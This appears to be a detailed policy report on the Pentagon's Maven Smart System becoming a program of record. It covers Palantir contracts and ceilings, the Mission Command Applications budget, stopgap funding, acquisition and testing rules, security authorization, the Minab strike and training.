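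According to HigherGov, any Defense Department agency can order through the agreement, and no single order may exceed $1 billion. Agencies outside the Army began to use it early. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the military's networks, ordered licenses to evaluate Palantir's software for financial work, and another order supplies licenses at the Washington Navy Yard. Neither order's record mentions MSS. The agreement was therefore already suitable for a program used by every service and command, and Feinberg didn't need a new contract.

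CDAO's MSS order of 21 November 2025 made up most of the agreement's early use. Federal Compass puts commitments by all the agreement's users at $414.1 million, or 4% of the ceiling. The CDAO order accounted for $252.5 million of that, or about three-fifths. The total seems to date from around the end of 2025, since the latest order listed is from 30 December. Voidly, which republishes federal spending data, puts the CDAO order at $270.1 million as of March 2026.

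### From a ceiling to a payment

The Army placed a smaller order in January 2026, which shows that a contract's ceiling is a poor guide to spending. HigherGov attributes the order to Army Sustainment Command and describes it only as "Maven Smart System (MSS)", so the price may include support as well as licenses. The order runs from 30 January 2026 to 29 January 2027.

This order is worth up to $3,220,374 and falls under the agreement's $10 billion ceiling, which all the agreement's users share. As of the record's last update, on 7 May 2026, the Army had obligated, or legally committed, about $1.1 million to the order. It had not yet obligated the other $2.1 million.

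Payment comes last, after Palantir has delivered something. The record doesn't show how much the Army had paid, but it couldn't lawfully have paid more than the $1.1 million obligated at that point. When the order ends, the Army can order more licenses, fewer, or none. Palantir has no claim to further orders, even if part of the $10 billion is unused.

Some even smaller purchases cover staff instead of software. One order under the agreement pays for Palantir's field staff to support MSS at Fort Knox for the Army's V Corps, according to Govly, another contract database.

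In May 2025, the Pentagon raised the main contract's ceiling from $480 million to $1.275 billion. HigherGov's record of the contract, last changed that September, lists orders worth $328.9 million, of which the government had obligated $292.7 million. CDAO had therefore not yet used any of the extra room. Demand did grow as the Pentagon expected, since CDAO's November order brings the combined total to nearly $600 million, but CDAO placed that order through the Army's agreement rather than the main contract.

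### What changes, and what happened to the old contract

The new status is meant to put one office in charge of MSS and give buyers one way to order it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, CDAO paid for the licenses and managed the text-based functions before the memo, while NGA handled the imagery work, including the computer-vision models. Under Feinberg's order, the office that pays for the licenses also runs the system. Commands and services can order from the same price list, so a service that wants MSS no longer needs a separate contract like the one the Army Research Laboratory arranged in 2024.

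The department could use a single buying route without program-of-record status, as CDAO's November order shows. The memo made that route mandatory for MSS. This could help the program office track the department's total purchases and claim the volume discounts, although separate orders from the services could still make the total hard to follow.

Palantir is still the supplier. The Army awarded it both the 2024 contract and the Enterprise Agreement without competition, and in the agreement's records the Army gave as its reason that only one company could provide the product. The Pentagon also still licenses MSS as a commercial product. Its fiscal 2027 budget documents describe a program that pays for licenses, engineering support and cloud computing, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*.

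A less visible change is how the government classifies the purchase. Officials recorded the 2024 contract as research and development and did not use the procedures for commercial items, but the Enterprise Agreement uses them. Sellers usually don't have to certify their costs under those procedures, so the change should make orders simpler but may leave the Pentagon knowing less about what the software costs Palantir to provide.

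Most new buying seems to have moved to the agreement, but no public record shows that the Pentagon has closed the old contract. CDAO's November order runs until 31 May 2029, three days after the old contract's last ordering date, which suggests that CDAO moved the remaining years of its plan to the agreement. CSIS says MSS work was added in fall 2025 to the contract whose ceiling rose in May 2025. That contract covered MSS from the start, so CSIS probably meant the November order.

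The laboratory's contract for the services also seems to be winding down. According to Voidly, an order for MSS licenses under that contract had a listed end date of 31 March 2026, and the government had obligated $70.7 million on the order. But the contract allows work until September 2029, and there is no record of its closure either.

HigherGov's copy of the main contract's record still listed it as "open" in June 2026. That isn't strong evidence of continued use, because nobody had updated the entry since September 2025 and the Pentagon can stop placing orders under an indefinite-delivery contract without formally ending it. Earlier orders may also need to be completed before officials can close the contract. On paper, about $946 million of the ceiling remains unused, and CDAO could still place orders until May 2029 unless the Pentagon has ended the contract.

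## Where the money comes from

An indefinite-delivery contract contains no money, so to order MSS licenses through the Army Enterprise Agreement, CDAO or a service has to use funds that Congress has already provided for that kind of purchase. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to fund the program that pays for MSS at about eight times the amount it had planned to spend in fiscal 2026. Congress had not approved the request by early December, and a temporary law was holding most military spending near the previous year's level.

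### From plan to payment

The process starts with the Future Years Defense Program (FYDP), which in this budget covers fiscal 2027 to 2031. Services and agencies estimate what each program will need in each year, and the Secretary of Defense's staff decides among competing claims. Only the first year's figures go to Congress as the President's request, so members don't vote on the later ones.

Congress handles the request in two bills. The House and Senate armed services committees write an authorization bill, which sets policy for military programs and recommends how much to spend on them. The appropriations committees write the bill that provides the money. An authorized program can still receive nothing, or a different amount from the one recommended.

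Once an appropriation becomes law, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the President's budget office, releases the funds to the department. OpenOMB's *Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-wide* reproduces the releases for the account that pays for MSS. The account received $35.0 billion for fiscal 2026 under a law President Trump signed on 3 February 2026, four months into the fiscal year. An office with a share of that money can obligate it by signing an order, and Palantir collects payment as it delivers.

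### Research, procurement and operating money

Congress appropriates money for particular purposes and sets a deadline for obligating it. Research money pays for design and testing, and an office normally has two years to obligate it. Procurement money pays for finished equipment in quantity and normally lasts three years, or five for ships. Operating money pays for fuel, repairs, training and routine services, and most of it lasts one year. The deadlines roughly match the work, since a missile contract takes longer to negotiate than a fuel order. The one-year limit on operating money also lets Congress review running costs every year. After the deadline, an office can use what remains to settle existing orders but can't sign new ones.

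These categories suit tanks better than software. In a single month, CDAO might renew MSS licenses, pay engineers to connect a new source of data, and rent more computing power. The licenses and computing power look like running costs and the engineering looks like development, but users experience all three as the same product. Congress has let the Pentagon try a combined category, "software and digital technology pilot programs", in which one fund can cover development, purchase and upkeep. The Pentagon uses it for the Global Command and Control System, an older joint command system, but not for MSS.

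A project without its own budget line depends on money that Congress gave to other offices for broader purposes. MSS was developed this way, with money from the Army, NGA and CDAO. Any of the three could have reduced its contribution because of a cut elsewhere, even if no one had decided that the military needed less of MSS.

The Pentagon also could not easily make up a large shortfall. In its report on the fiscal 2026 defense bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2025) set a $15 million threshold for "reprogramming", or moving money from one budget line to another. Above that threshold, the department needs the congressional committees to agree. Fifteen million dollars would pay for four or five orders like the one the Army placed for MSS in January 2026, but is only about 1% of what the Pentagon wants for wider access to the system in 2027.

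### The line that pays for MSS

The Pentagon pays for MSS mainly through a program called Mission Command Applications. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027 to move beyond ‘fragmented’* gives the program's budget figures from 2025 to 2031. In the budget documents, officials attributed the 2027 increase to the move "from rapidly deployed product to program of record", which is the clearest public link between the new status and funding.

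Even so, the program has no line of its own in the main budget tables. HigherGov's *JADC2 Development and Experimentation Activities* describes it as one project within a larger line of that name (JADC2 is the older name for CJADC2). The line's other projects have included software for moving data between systems and a series of worldwide experiments. The Department of War's (the Defense Department's name since September 2025) table of research spending, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), lists the line as program element 0604122D8Z, in a management support category of the "Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide" appropriation.

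| Fiscal year | Mission Command Applications | The whole budget line |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Over $103 million | $413.2 million |
| 2026 | Over $240 million | $568.6 million, including $275.0 million in one-time money |
| 2027 | Over $2 billion requested | $2,109.9 million requested |
| 2028 to 2031 | Over $1.9 billion a year planned | Outside the table's range |

The 2025 figure for the line combines $271.6 million that the Pentagon recorded under management support with $141.6 million it recorded under system development. The one-time money in 2026 came from Public Law 119-21, the tax and spending law of July 2025, which gave the military a large sum outside the annual budget.

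Mission Command Applications accounts for nearly all of the budget line in 2027, so outsiders can follow its spending fairly well for now. They could not in earlier years, when the program made up less than half of the line. A separate program element would be better evidence that MSS has the standing of an established program than the 2027 request is.

The request for Mission Command Applications is a little over eight times the 2026 figure of $240 million. That ratio may overstate the growth, because the 2026 figure may leave out some or all of the one-time money. With that money included, the line as a whole would grow to 3.7 times its 2026 size, which is still a very large increase for one year.

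The plan comes to at least $9.6 billion over five years, with $2 billion in 2027 and $1.9 billion in each of the next four years. That total is close to the $10 billion ceiling of the Army Enterprise Agreement, but the two are hard to compare because the agreement lasts up to ten years and covers all of Palantir's products. The Pentagon wants over $1.5 billion to widen access to MSS in 2027 alone, more than the $1.275 billion ceiling that was meant to cover the May 2024 contract for five years.

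The figures for 2028 to 2031 are much less certain than the fiscal 2027 request. In March 2024, according to HigherGov, the Pentagon expected to ask for $199.9 million in fiscal 2027 for the whole budget line. Two years later it asked for more than ten times that. The Pentagon had not anticipated a rapid rise in demand, and its figures for 2028 to 2031 could be just as wrong if demand falls.

The larger budget request more likely came out of the same decision as MSS's new status than from Feinberg's memo. The Pentagon released the budget documents on 21 April, six weeks after he signed the memo, and a defense budget takes most of a year to assemble. Officials had probably settled on a large increase earlier, perhaps during the review of MSS that Feinberg ordered in August 2025.

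### Who would receive it

Palantir would not receive all of the $2 billion. According to DefenseScoop, Mission Command Applications pays for licenses, engineering support and cloud computing, but also for other companies to build applications on top of MSS and fill gaps in CJADC2. Another $60 million in the 2027 request is for a Virtual Joint Operations Center, a command center that troops with poor connections can open in a web browser.

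Subtracting that $60 million and the money for MSS access leaves perhaps $400 million to $500 million for everything else. Palantir's share is hard to estimate more closely because wider access to MSS requires more computing as well as more licenses. The access money is part of the Joint Force AI-Enabled Headquarters initiative, and a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell DefenseScoop more about it.

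The Pentagon buys MSS as a commercial product but pays for it largely with research funds, which is also unusual. Some of the work, such as connecting new data sources and building applications, does resemble research, but licenses for more than 100,000 people look more like an operating cost. If the Pentagon or Congress later decides that the licenses belong in the operating budget, CDAO will need a different appropriation and will probably have one year to obligate it instead of two.

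### The $2.3 billion figure

In April, SpaceNews' *Pentagon seeks $2.3 billion for Maven AI battlefield system* reported that the Pentagon wanted $2.3 billion over five years for MSS and the Joint Fires Network, a project that connects battlefield intelligence to weapons. That is incompatible with a request of $2.1 billion for a single year. The $2.1 billion figure is right, but it almost certainly covers more than one year.

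The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System (MSS) and the Joint Fires Network in the 2027 request. This appears to be funding for one year, because the same list labels some other entries as multi-year money, including $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, but not the entry for MSS. The research table also supports this reading. For fiscal 2027, it shows $2,109.9 million for the line that includes MSS and $35.0 million for the Joint Fires Network, a total of $2,144.9 million. The remaining $150 million or so must come from elsewhere in the budget, such as the services' own spending on the network.

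The mistake made the increase look smaller than it was. SpaceNews compared the $2.3 billion with "nearly $1.3 billion through 2029", which was the ceiling of the 2024 contract, not a budget. The Pentagon's actual plan for Mission Command Applications over the same five years is more than four times the sum SpaceNews reported.

### What the committees did

By 10 August, three of the four committees that handle the defense budget had finished their versions (McDougall, *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget*, 2026). Both armed services committees had written authorization bills, and the House Appropriations Committee had approved its spending bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026).

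Congressional committees' disagreements with the Pentagon over weapons were small compared with the whole budget. For selected weapon systems, the Congressional Research Service found that House appropriators proposed $3.2 billion less in regular funding than the Pentagon requested. The House Armed Services Committee proposed $1.7 billion more, and its Senate counterpart proposed the amount requested, though both armed services committees moved money between systems.

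The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its bill last, on 16 November. The bill would provide nearly $1.1 trillion, including nearly $69 billion that the committee moved into the regular budget after the administration had wanted it as one-time money. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the committee complained that one-time sums leave programs without steady funding. It also noted that the Pentagon had obligated only half of its money from Public Law 119-21 almost a year after Congress passed the law.

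These totals are a poor guide to what will happen to MSS, because appropriators decide line by line and can cut one program while approving the rest of the budget. A line that grows from $294 million in regular funding to $2.1 billion is an obvious target for cuts. Neither committee's figure provides CDAO any money until both chambers pass the same bill and the President signs it.

The MSS request has one advantage over most of the Pentagon's AI plans, because all of it is in the regular annual budget. The $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, nearly four-fifths of the request for AI and CJADC2, depends on a separate one-time spending law. Congress had not yet taken up that legislation in late October, according to *FY 2027 Defense Funding* (Daniels, 2026).

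### What the stopgap law allows

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full-year defense appropriation. Congress had passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that funds the government until 11 December while members negotiate. The House gave it final approval on 1 September (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

As of 7 December, negotiators had not agreed on what should follow the current stopgap (Cohen, 2026, *BGOV Budget*). A House draft from the next day, the *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027. The draft would fund Congress, military construction and veterans' programs for the full year, but not the main defense budget. If it became law, MSS would rely on temporary funding for nearly half of the fiscal year.

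A continuing resolution generally lets existing programs keep spending at the previous year's rate. It usually bars the Pentagon from starting new programs or increasing production, so that a temporary law doesn't settle questions Congress is still debating. Congress can write exceptions for particular projects, and the current law has special terms for some nuclear weapons facilities.

MSS is probably not a new program for this purpose, even if its status is new, because Congress funded Mission Command Applications in 2026. CDAO can therefore keep supporting current users, but it would have much less money than requested for the planned expansion. At the regular 2026 rate, the budget line would receive about $58 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December, compared with $416 million at the rate requested for 2027. By 19 March, the totals would be about $137 million and $983 million.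 These figures assume an even rate of spending and no exception for MSS. The Virtual Joint Operations Center might have to wait altogether if budget officials consider it a new project.

CDAO can still pay for orders with any 2026 research money it didn't obligate last year, because the Office of Management and Budget (2026) lists that money as available through fiscal 2027. Some of the one-time money may also remain.

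CDAO may have used one-time money from Public Law 119-21 for its large MSS order of November 2025, which it placed more than ten weeks before the regular 2026 appropriation became law. The order's later value, $270.1 million, is close to the $275.0 million from that law that the Pentagon planned to spend on the budget line. However, funds left over from 2025 could have paid for part of the order. The 2027 request for the line contains no new one-time money, so a prompt regular appropriation matters more than it did last year.

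### The delay of 2022

A stopgap spending law had delayed a reorganization of Maven once before. The Pentagon needed the fiscal 2023 budget to move the money for dividing Project Maven between NGA and CDAO, but in September 2022 Congress passed a continuing resolution instead. In October, Margaret Palmieri, then CDAO's deputy chief, told a symposium that the resolution was "really the one thing that has prevented the whole transition". Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, related her remarks to the parts of the project that were going to CDAO.

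The dates support Palmieri in blaming Congress for the delay, though any official has an obvious reason to do so. Congress passed the full-year budget at the end of December, and NGA took over its share within weeks.

The 2026 transition was less exposed to this problem because Feinberg could give CDAO responsibility for MSS without waiting for Congress, and CDAO already had a budget line to pay for it. But he could not speed up the larger appropriation. His deadline was the last day of fiscal 2026, so if the department met it, MSS became a program of record just before a stopgap that withheld most of the intended increase.

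Stopgaps can also last much longer than they did in 2022. The military spent all of fiscal 2025 under a continuing resolution, which the Senate Appropriations Committee said had never happened before. If it happened again in 2027, CDAO could not expand MSS as planned unless Congress wrote an exception for the system or the Pentagon won approval to move money from other lines.

### How programs of record end

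A line in the five-year plan does not protect MSS's funding, because neither the Pentagon nor Congress has to keep to the plan. Some coverage of the March memo nevertheless described the new status as a guarantee. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* said it would lock in multi-year funding and give MSS a "protected line item" in the plan.

Being in the plan still helps MSS, because budget officials usually start from last year's figures. Its supporters once had to find money for it in several offices' budgets. Now an official who wants to remove it from the plan has to propose the cut and defend that proposal against the commands that use the software.

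The Army's M10 Booker shows that program-of-record status may do little to protect a program when leaders change their minds. The Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun, was built to support light infantry. It was a program of record with a production contract, and the Army planned to buy about 500. In June 2025, after the first vehicles had been built, the Army ended the contract and abandoned full production without Congress having to cancel the program. Its leaders had concluded that the vehicle was too heavy for the units it was supposed to help.

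Other established programs have also been canceled, and the Pentagon counts the end of the Navy's Constellation-class frigate among the savings in its 2027 budget. Congress sometimes funds programs that the Pentagon planned to cancel. The Air Force planned to cancel the E-7 Wedgetail, a radar aircraft, but House appropriators included almost $1.6 billion to develop it, according to Breaking Defense's *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27* (2026). By then Pentagon leaders had also dropped the plan to cancel it.

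MSS is much harder to cancel than the Booker was. The Army could give up a vehicle that had barely reached its units, but every combatant command already uses MSS, and Central Command has used it to fight a war. A more realistic risk is that MSS will expand more slowly than the Pentagon has planned, since Congress could halve the 2027 request and still leave Mission Command Applications with about four times its 2026 budget.

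## Acquisition rules, testing and accountability

Before Feinberg's memo, the Pentagon could use MSS with little more than a contract, funding and permission to run it on military networks. A formal program must normally also have an approved statement of need, an accountable manager, a buying strategy, a cost estimate, a test plan, and a senior official who decides whether it can move to the next stage.

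Prototypes get some scrutiny. According to Inside Defense, the Defense Department's inspector general reported in January 2022 on whether the Army and the Project Maven team had followed the rules for monitoring the project's contracts. But a review of contract management doesn't assess how well the software works in a headquarters.

### The software acquisition pathway

The Pentagon has six sets of rules, called pathways, for buying different kinds of things, according to *DOD Mandates Use of Software Acquisition Pathway for Software Development Procurements*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Congress ordered the software pathway in the defense act for fiscal 2020. The Department of Defense's *Operation of the Software Acquisition Pathway* (2020), or Instruction 5000.87, divides the pathway into a planning phase and an execution phase. A January paper from the Department of Defense (2026)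 describes the same two phases.

Planning begins when a "decision authority", normally the senior acquisition official of a service or agency, records why the program suits the pathway and chooses a program manager. A military sponsor drafts a statement of needs, and the manager works out how to meet them. The program can move to execution once five documents are ready.

| Document | Contents | Who is responsible |
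|---|---|---|
| Capability needs statement | What users need the software to do, in order of priority | The sponsor |
| User agreement | How users will take part, and who decides what goes into each release | The sponsor and the program manager |
| Acquisition strategy | How the program will buy, deliver, secure and maintain the software | The program manager, with the decision authority's approval |
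| Test strategy | Which independent organizations will test the software, and how | The decision authority, and in some cases the Pentagon's operational test office |
| Cost estimate | The expected cost, with yearly updates | The program office |

In the execution phase, developers build an early version for users to try. The program must put a version into real operations within a year of first committing money to development, and deliver improvements at least once a year after that. Testing continues throughout, with as much automation as possible. Each year the sponsor and the users judge whether the improvements are worth the money.

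These steps suit a program that starts before its software exists. Officials would have to write the needs statement for MSS after commanders had built their routines around the system, and could easily describe Palantir's product instead of the underlying need. The instruction lets existing programs switch to the pathway under a tailored plan, but it has no special remedy for this problem.

The cost estimate could be useful because commercial buying may give the Pentagon little insight into Palantir's costs. The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 bill would also make contractors tell the Pentagon when a price rises more than 25% above the agreed bid or the previous year's price, as Obis reported in *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA*.

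Programs on the software pathway don't count as major defense acquisition programs, however much they cost. MSS would otherwise be a strong candidate for that category, given how much research money the Pentagon wants for it in fiscal 2027.

### The 2025 reforms, and where MSS fits

In 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred route for weapons and business software. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *SW Lethality Directive FAQs* (2025), any combat, support or business program could use it. Programs still in planning, without a signed acquisition strategy, were to move to the pathway or combine it with another.

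A broader reorganization followed in November. The Pentagon replaced its program executive officers, who had each supervised a group of related programs, with "portfolio acquisition executives", according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The plan for this change, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, also has a section headed "Reduce Test Oversight".

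No public document appears to say whether MSS is on the software pathway, or which portfolio executive, if any, supervises it. The 2020 instruction covers "custom software capabilities developed for the DoD", but the core of MSS is a commercial product that Palantir licenses to many users, so it would not obviously qualify. However, engineers also do custom work to connect new data sources and build applications for MSS, and Hegseth's directive is much broader than the original instruction. The department might therefore buy the licenses as an ordinary commercial product and manage the custom work under the pathway. That would be sensible, but officials have not confirmed it.

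### What "rigorous testing" commits anyone to

Feinberg wrote that the new status would "ensure use of rigorous testing and evaluation standards". In the passages reporters have published, he does not name the standards, choose a tester, set a date or require anyone to report the results, so his statement alone commits the program office to very little. If MSS is on the software pathway, the test strategy creates a firmer obligation, but the official who approves it may work for the same organization that runs the program.

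The main independent check is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which Congress created in 1983 after several weapons failed in testing or combat. The services' test organizations normally run the tests, while DOT&E approves their plans and judges whether the results show that a system is effective, suitable and survivable in realistic conditions. On the software pathway, it has this power only over programs on its oversight list.

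Outsiders can no longer easily follow that list. The current version, on DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) page, requires a military access card. DOT&E's *Publications* page once linked to a public version, but it was dated 14 May 2026, more than four months before Feinberg's deadline, so it can't show whether the office added MSS later in the year.

DOT&E doesn't seem to have published an evaluation of MSS. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no chapter on MSS among the department-wide or Army programs, although MSS was already in wide use that year. The report does have chapters on two less prominent command systems, the Global Command and Control System and the Army's command post software. It covers the year before the memo, so it can't show whether Feinberg's promise has had any effect.

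Most of the public evidence about performance comes from people who build or use the software. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, described some of it in *Defense Command and Control* (2025). About every three months, CDAO holds a Global Information Dominance Experiment, which combines live data on operational networks to work on a particular military problem. Central Command told GAO that methods from one of these experiments had let it identify and act on ten times as many targets a day. The 18th Airborne Corps, whose exercises helped produce MSS, said its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day in one operation and might reach 5,000 a day with better AI.

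Neither figure measures how many of the targets were correct. An experiment can show that a method works and help engineers improve it, but an operational test should also measure how often it fails and whether tired or hurried users notice. DOT&E's annual report, discussing AI in general, calls it "more critical than ever" to study the usability of systems and the workload, fatigue and frustration of their operators.

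Any test results for MSS would also go out of date quickly. The Pentagon plans to add AI agents, which can carry out tasks on their own, to command systems such as MSS under a project called Agent Network, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). The Pentagon is also replacing Claude with other companies' language models. Good results with one model are weak evidence of how MSS would perform with the next, so testers would need to repeat at least part of their work after each major change.

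### The cuts at the test office

DOT&E has fewer people for this work than it had two years ago. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to drop any functions the law did not require and to cut its civilian staff, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) put the loss at nearly 100 civilian posts. The Project on Government Oversight's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* said the office had lost more than half its staff.

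The oversight list also shrank, from 251 programs to 152 by POGO's count and from 265 to 173 by Defense News's. The two may have used lists from different dates, but both counts fell by more than a third. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on the "middle tier", a fast pathway for prototypes and early production. Its staff told GAO that the services might use that pathway to avoid some tests.

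GAO found that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight" that DOT&E can provide. The office lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder for staff to oversee classified programs, a problem directly relevant to a system like MSS. A halt in work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

GAO has also recommended changes to testing policy, including giving testers a role in acquisition strategies and getting more feedback from users. The department accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations in full and five in part, and rejected one. Involving testers earlier would help most new programs, but it is too late to do that for MSS, which had tens of thousands of users before it had a program office.

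### What an authorizing official checks

Security authorization is a separate process in which an authorizing official decides whether the risk of running MSS on military networks is acceptable. The official does not judge whether it picks the right targets. Specialists first check who can log in, how the system encrypts data and records users' actions, and how quickly its engineers fix known flaws. The program office then sets dates for repairing any weaknesses they find. After weighing the remaining risk against the need for the system, the official can permit it to run, permit it with conditions, or refuse. The official can also withdraw permission later.

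Officials who want to deliver software quickly often see this process as an obstacle. In September, Stanley called authorization one of the "clear bottlenecks" and said that getting from a first announcement to permission to operate could take 18 months, according to Defense One. His office was trying out AI to speed up approvals. Software could surely handle some of the paperwork that causes the delay, but specialists also need time to find weaknesses.

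Feinberg's order moved this duty from NGA to Michael's undersecretariat while MSS was helping to direct strikes on Iran. The new authorizing official would inherit NGA's decisions and its list of unrepaired weaknesses, and would at first have to rely largely on NGA's records. The system was also changing during the handover, and each new account, data source or device gives an attacker another possible way in. In May, Stanley told Congress that MSS teams had added new sources of intercepted signals and had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. CDAO was also installing equipment linked to MSS with forward units. MSS had over 50,000 users when Stanley testified and more than 100,000 in September.

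Refusing permission would also have been very hard in wartime, because it would have taken away a tool commanders were using every day. In practice, the new official could ask for repairs or restrict risky connections, but probably could not turn the system off. In peacetime, the official would have had more freedom to start again with a full security review after the handover.

This gives some support to the former senior defense official who told DefenseScoop that the rush had probably left security flaws. The new authorizing official should be able to explain how the department knows MSS is secure, even if the details must stay secret.

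### The GAO review of CJADC2

GAO's April 2025 review is the most thorough public audit of the wider effort that MSS belongs to. The auditors, who began work in December 2022, studied classified and unclassified plans, budgets and briefings. They also interviewed officials from the services, CDAO and all 11 combatant commands, but did not test any software.

They found that six years after CJADC2 began, the Pentagon still had no framework for deciding which investments served it or for measuring progress. Officials at several commands could not explain how their projects fitted into it. Central Command and European Command had separate systems for sharing data with allies, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each ran a large project. People who ran successful experiments had no good way to share what they learned, so others risked solving the same problems again.

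The team in charge of CJADC2 could not control some of the obstacles. Officials often classified data so restrictively that they could not share it with allies, and GAO found no one working on a solution. Companies' closed designs made it hard to connect systems. Several organizations also worried about depending on one contractor's AI software, which CDAO was using in its experiments. GAO did not name the contractor, but the description fits Palantir.

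GAO recommended that the Secretary of Defense set up a framework to guide investments and track progress, create a way to share lessons, and identify and address the main obstacles. The department agreed with two of the recommendations and partly agreed with the framework recommendation, saying its existing process for managing groups of programs could serve that purpose once it matured. GAO's public record still listed all three as open in July 2026.

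The March memo would provide part of the framework. According to DefenseScoop, Michael's CJADC2 plan was supposed to consider a single manager with "clear accountability for results". Program status would also give auditors something definite to examine. In briefings, the Pentagon had insisted that CJADC2 was not a program of record with set goals for cost, schedule and performance, which made its success hard to judge. MSS could have such goals, but the Pentagon has not published any.

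### The Minab strike

A US missile hit a girls' school in Minab on 28 February, nine days before Feinberg signed the memo, so the new status could not have prevented the strike. But the strike is still useful for judging what the status might change in a future campaign.

Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that about 120 children died. Press accounts citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The claim about outdated intelligence matches Central Command's preliminary finding that its maps were out of date. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

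Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). That may be true in that MSS correctly displayed the information it received, but the software's design could still have contributed, for example if it did not show users how old the information was, or if it let them approve targets faster than they could check them. Outsiders can't settle this without the Pentagon's findings.

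Program-of-record status would not have corrected the map. Intelligence agencies are largely responsible for keeping building records up to date, and a program office for MSS would not control their work. NGA's image-analysis program had been a program of record since November 2023, and an old label still reached a target list, though the faulty record may have come from another agency. Commanders would still have decided which targets to strike and how much checking each one needed.

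A well-run program could have made the mistake easier to catch. Its tests could have included sites whose use had changed, to measure how often reviewers noticed the change. The pathway's rules would also have required the program to record faults that users reported and schedule repairs. Congress would have had a named manager to question about the testing and the repairs. But program-of-record status alone would have made no difference unless someone had done the tests before the war.

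Stanley's testimony in May suggests that CDAO's leaders saw the campaign mainly as proof of success. He said MSS and the department's data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets, and added that "the question now is not whether it works". His written statement did not mention the school. The number of strikes shows that MSS can process targets quickly, but it doesn't settle whether MSS works, because a fast system can still pass on errors.

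### Operational security and its limits

The Pentagon has refused to discuss the transition, citing operational security. Some secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who knew which vehicles the AI tends to miss, or which parts of the network were poorly protected, could use that knowledge to hide forces or attack the system.

The former senior official found the explanation unconvincing because Hegseth was posting videos of American strikes on Iran at the same time. "If you're that worried about OPSEC, you wouldn't be showing these videos," the official told DefenseScoop. The comparison is imperfect because a video of an explosion reveals little about how the software works, but the department had also let Stanley demonstrate MSS in public. The former official thought the department was missing a chance to teach the public about responsible use of AI in war. Probasco said the system raised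 "some really gnarly questions" that Congress might want to oversee more closely.

The department also cited operational security when DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on 30 July 2026, calling the removal "a proactive measure". POGO found the files still at their old addresses in mid-August, so the change did little to keep them from a determined adversary. The law requires DOT&E to write an unclassified annual report and the department to post it publicly, and POGO argued that the removal appeared to break that law.

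Much of what the public doesn't know about MSS would be of little use to an enemy. The Pentagon could disclose which acquisition pathway the program follows, who manages it, whether DOT&E oversees it and whether it has an approved test strategy without revealing any weakness in the software.

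## Training, upkeep and adoption by each service

MSS would soon become useless without upkeep, because its data feeds, operating conditions and users keep changing. When the owner of a sensor changes its data format, the feed to MSS breaks. In 2024 Central Command's version of MSS drew on 179 data sources, according to reporting by Katrina Manson that CSIS cites, and someone had to maintain each connection. An AI model that learned to recognize vehicles in the desert does badly in snow. Officers move to new posts every few years, and many of their replacements have never used the system.

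Before the memo, NGA provided much of the routine support for MSS in addition to its imagery work. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Announcement of Maven Smart System Licensing for Marine Corps* (2025), a message to units, explains how new users got started. A Marine registered with NGA's login service and then requested an account at an address on NGA's network. Someone then reviewed the request by hand. Marines in the main combat formations who heard nothing within two business days could ask a field support representative attached to their formation. NGA also ran an online course and taught classes at its headquarters in Virginia, and units could ask NGA or Palantir to send a training team.

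| Part of upkeep | Before the memo | Under the memo |
|---|---|---|
| Licenses | CDAO paid for the combatant commands; services could buy their own | CDAO and the services order through the Army Enterprise Agreement |
| Cloud computing | NGA's Maven program supplied the infrastructure | CDAO's program office administers it; Michael's undersecretariat accepts the security risk |
| Data connections | CDAO, NGA and Palantir's engineers | CDAO's program office, with Palantir's engineers |
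| Updates | Palantir for the platform, NGA for the image-recognition models | Palantir for the platform; no public decision on NGA's models |
| Accounts and help | NGA, with field representatives in some units | CDAO's program office |
| Field engineers | Palantir, paid by the organization that ordered them | The same, through the Army Enterprise Agreement |
| Training | NGA and Palantir, with units arranging their own sessions | CDAO's program office takes over NGA's support; services build their own courses |

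The last column lists what Feinberg ordered, and officials have not confirmed that CDAO has taken over all of it. Training is the least certain entry. The published passages of the memo move "support activities" from NGA to CDAO without specifying whether that includes NGA's classes or who should teach the tens of thousands of people who have joined since.

### The support checklist

Military planners use a checklist called DOTMLPF-P when they introduce something new, which stands for doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. The checklist is meant to keep a service from assuming that the work is finished once it has bought the equipment.

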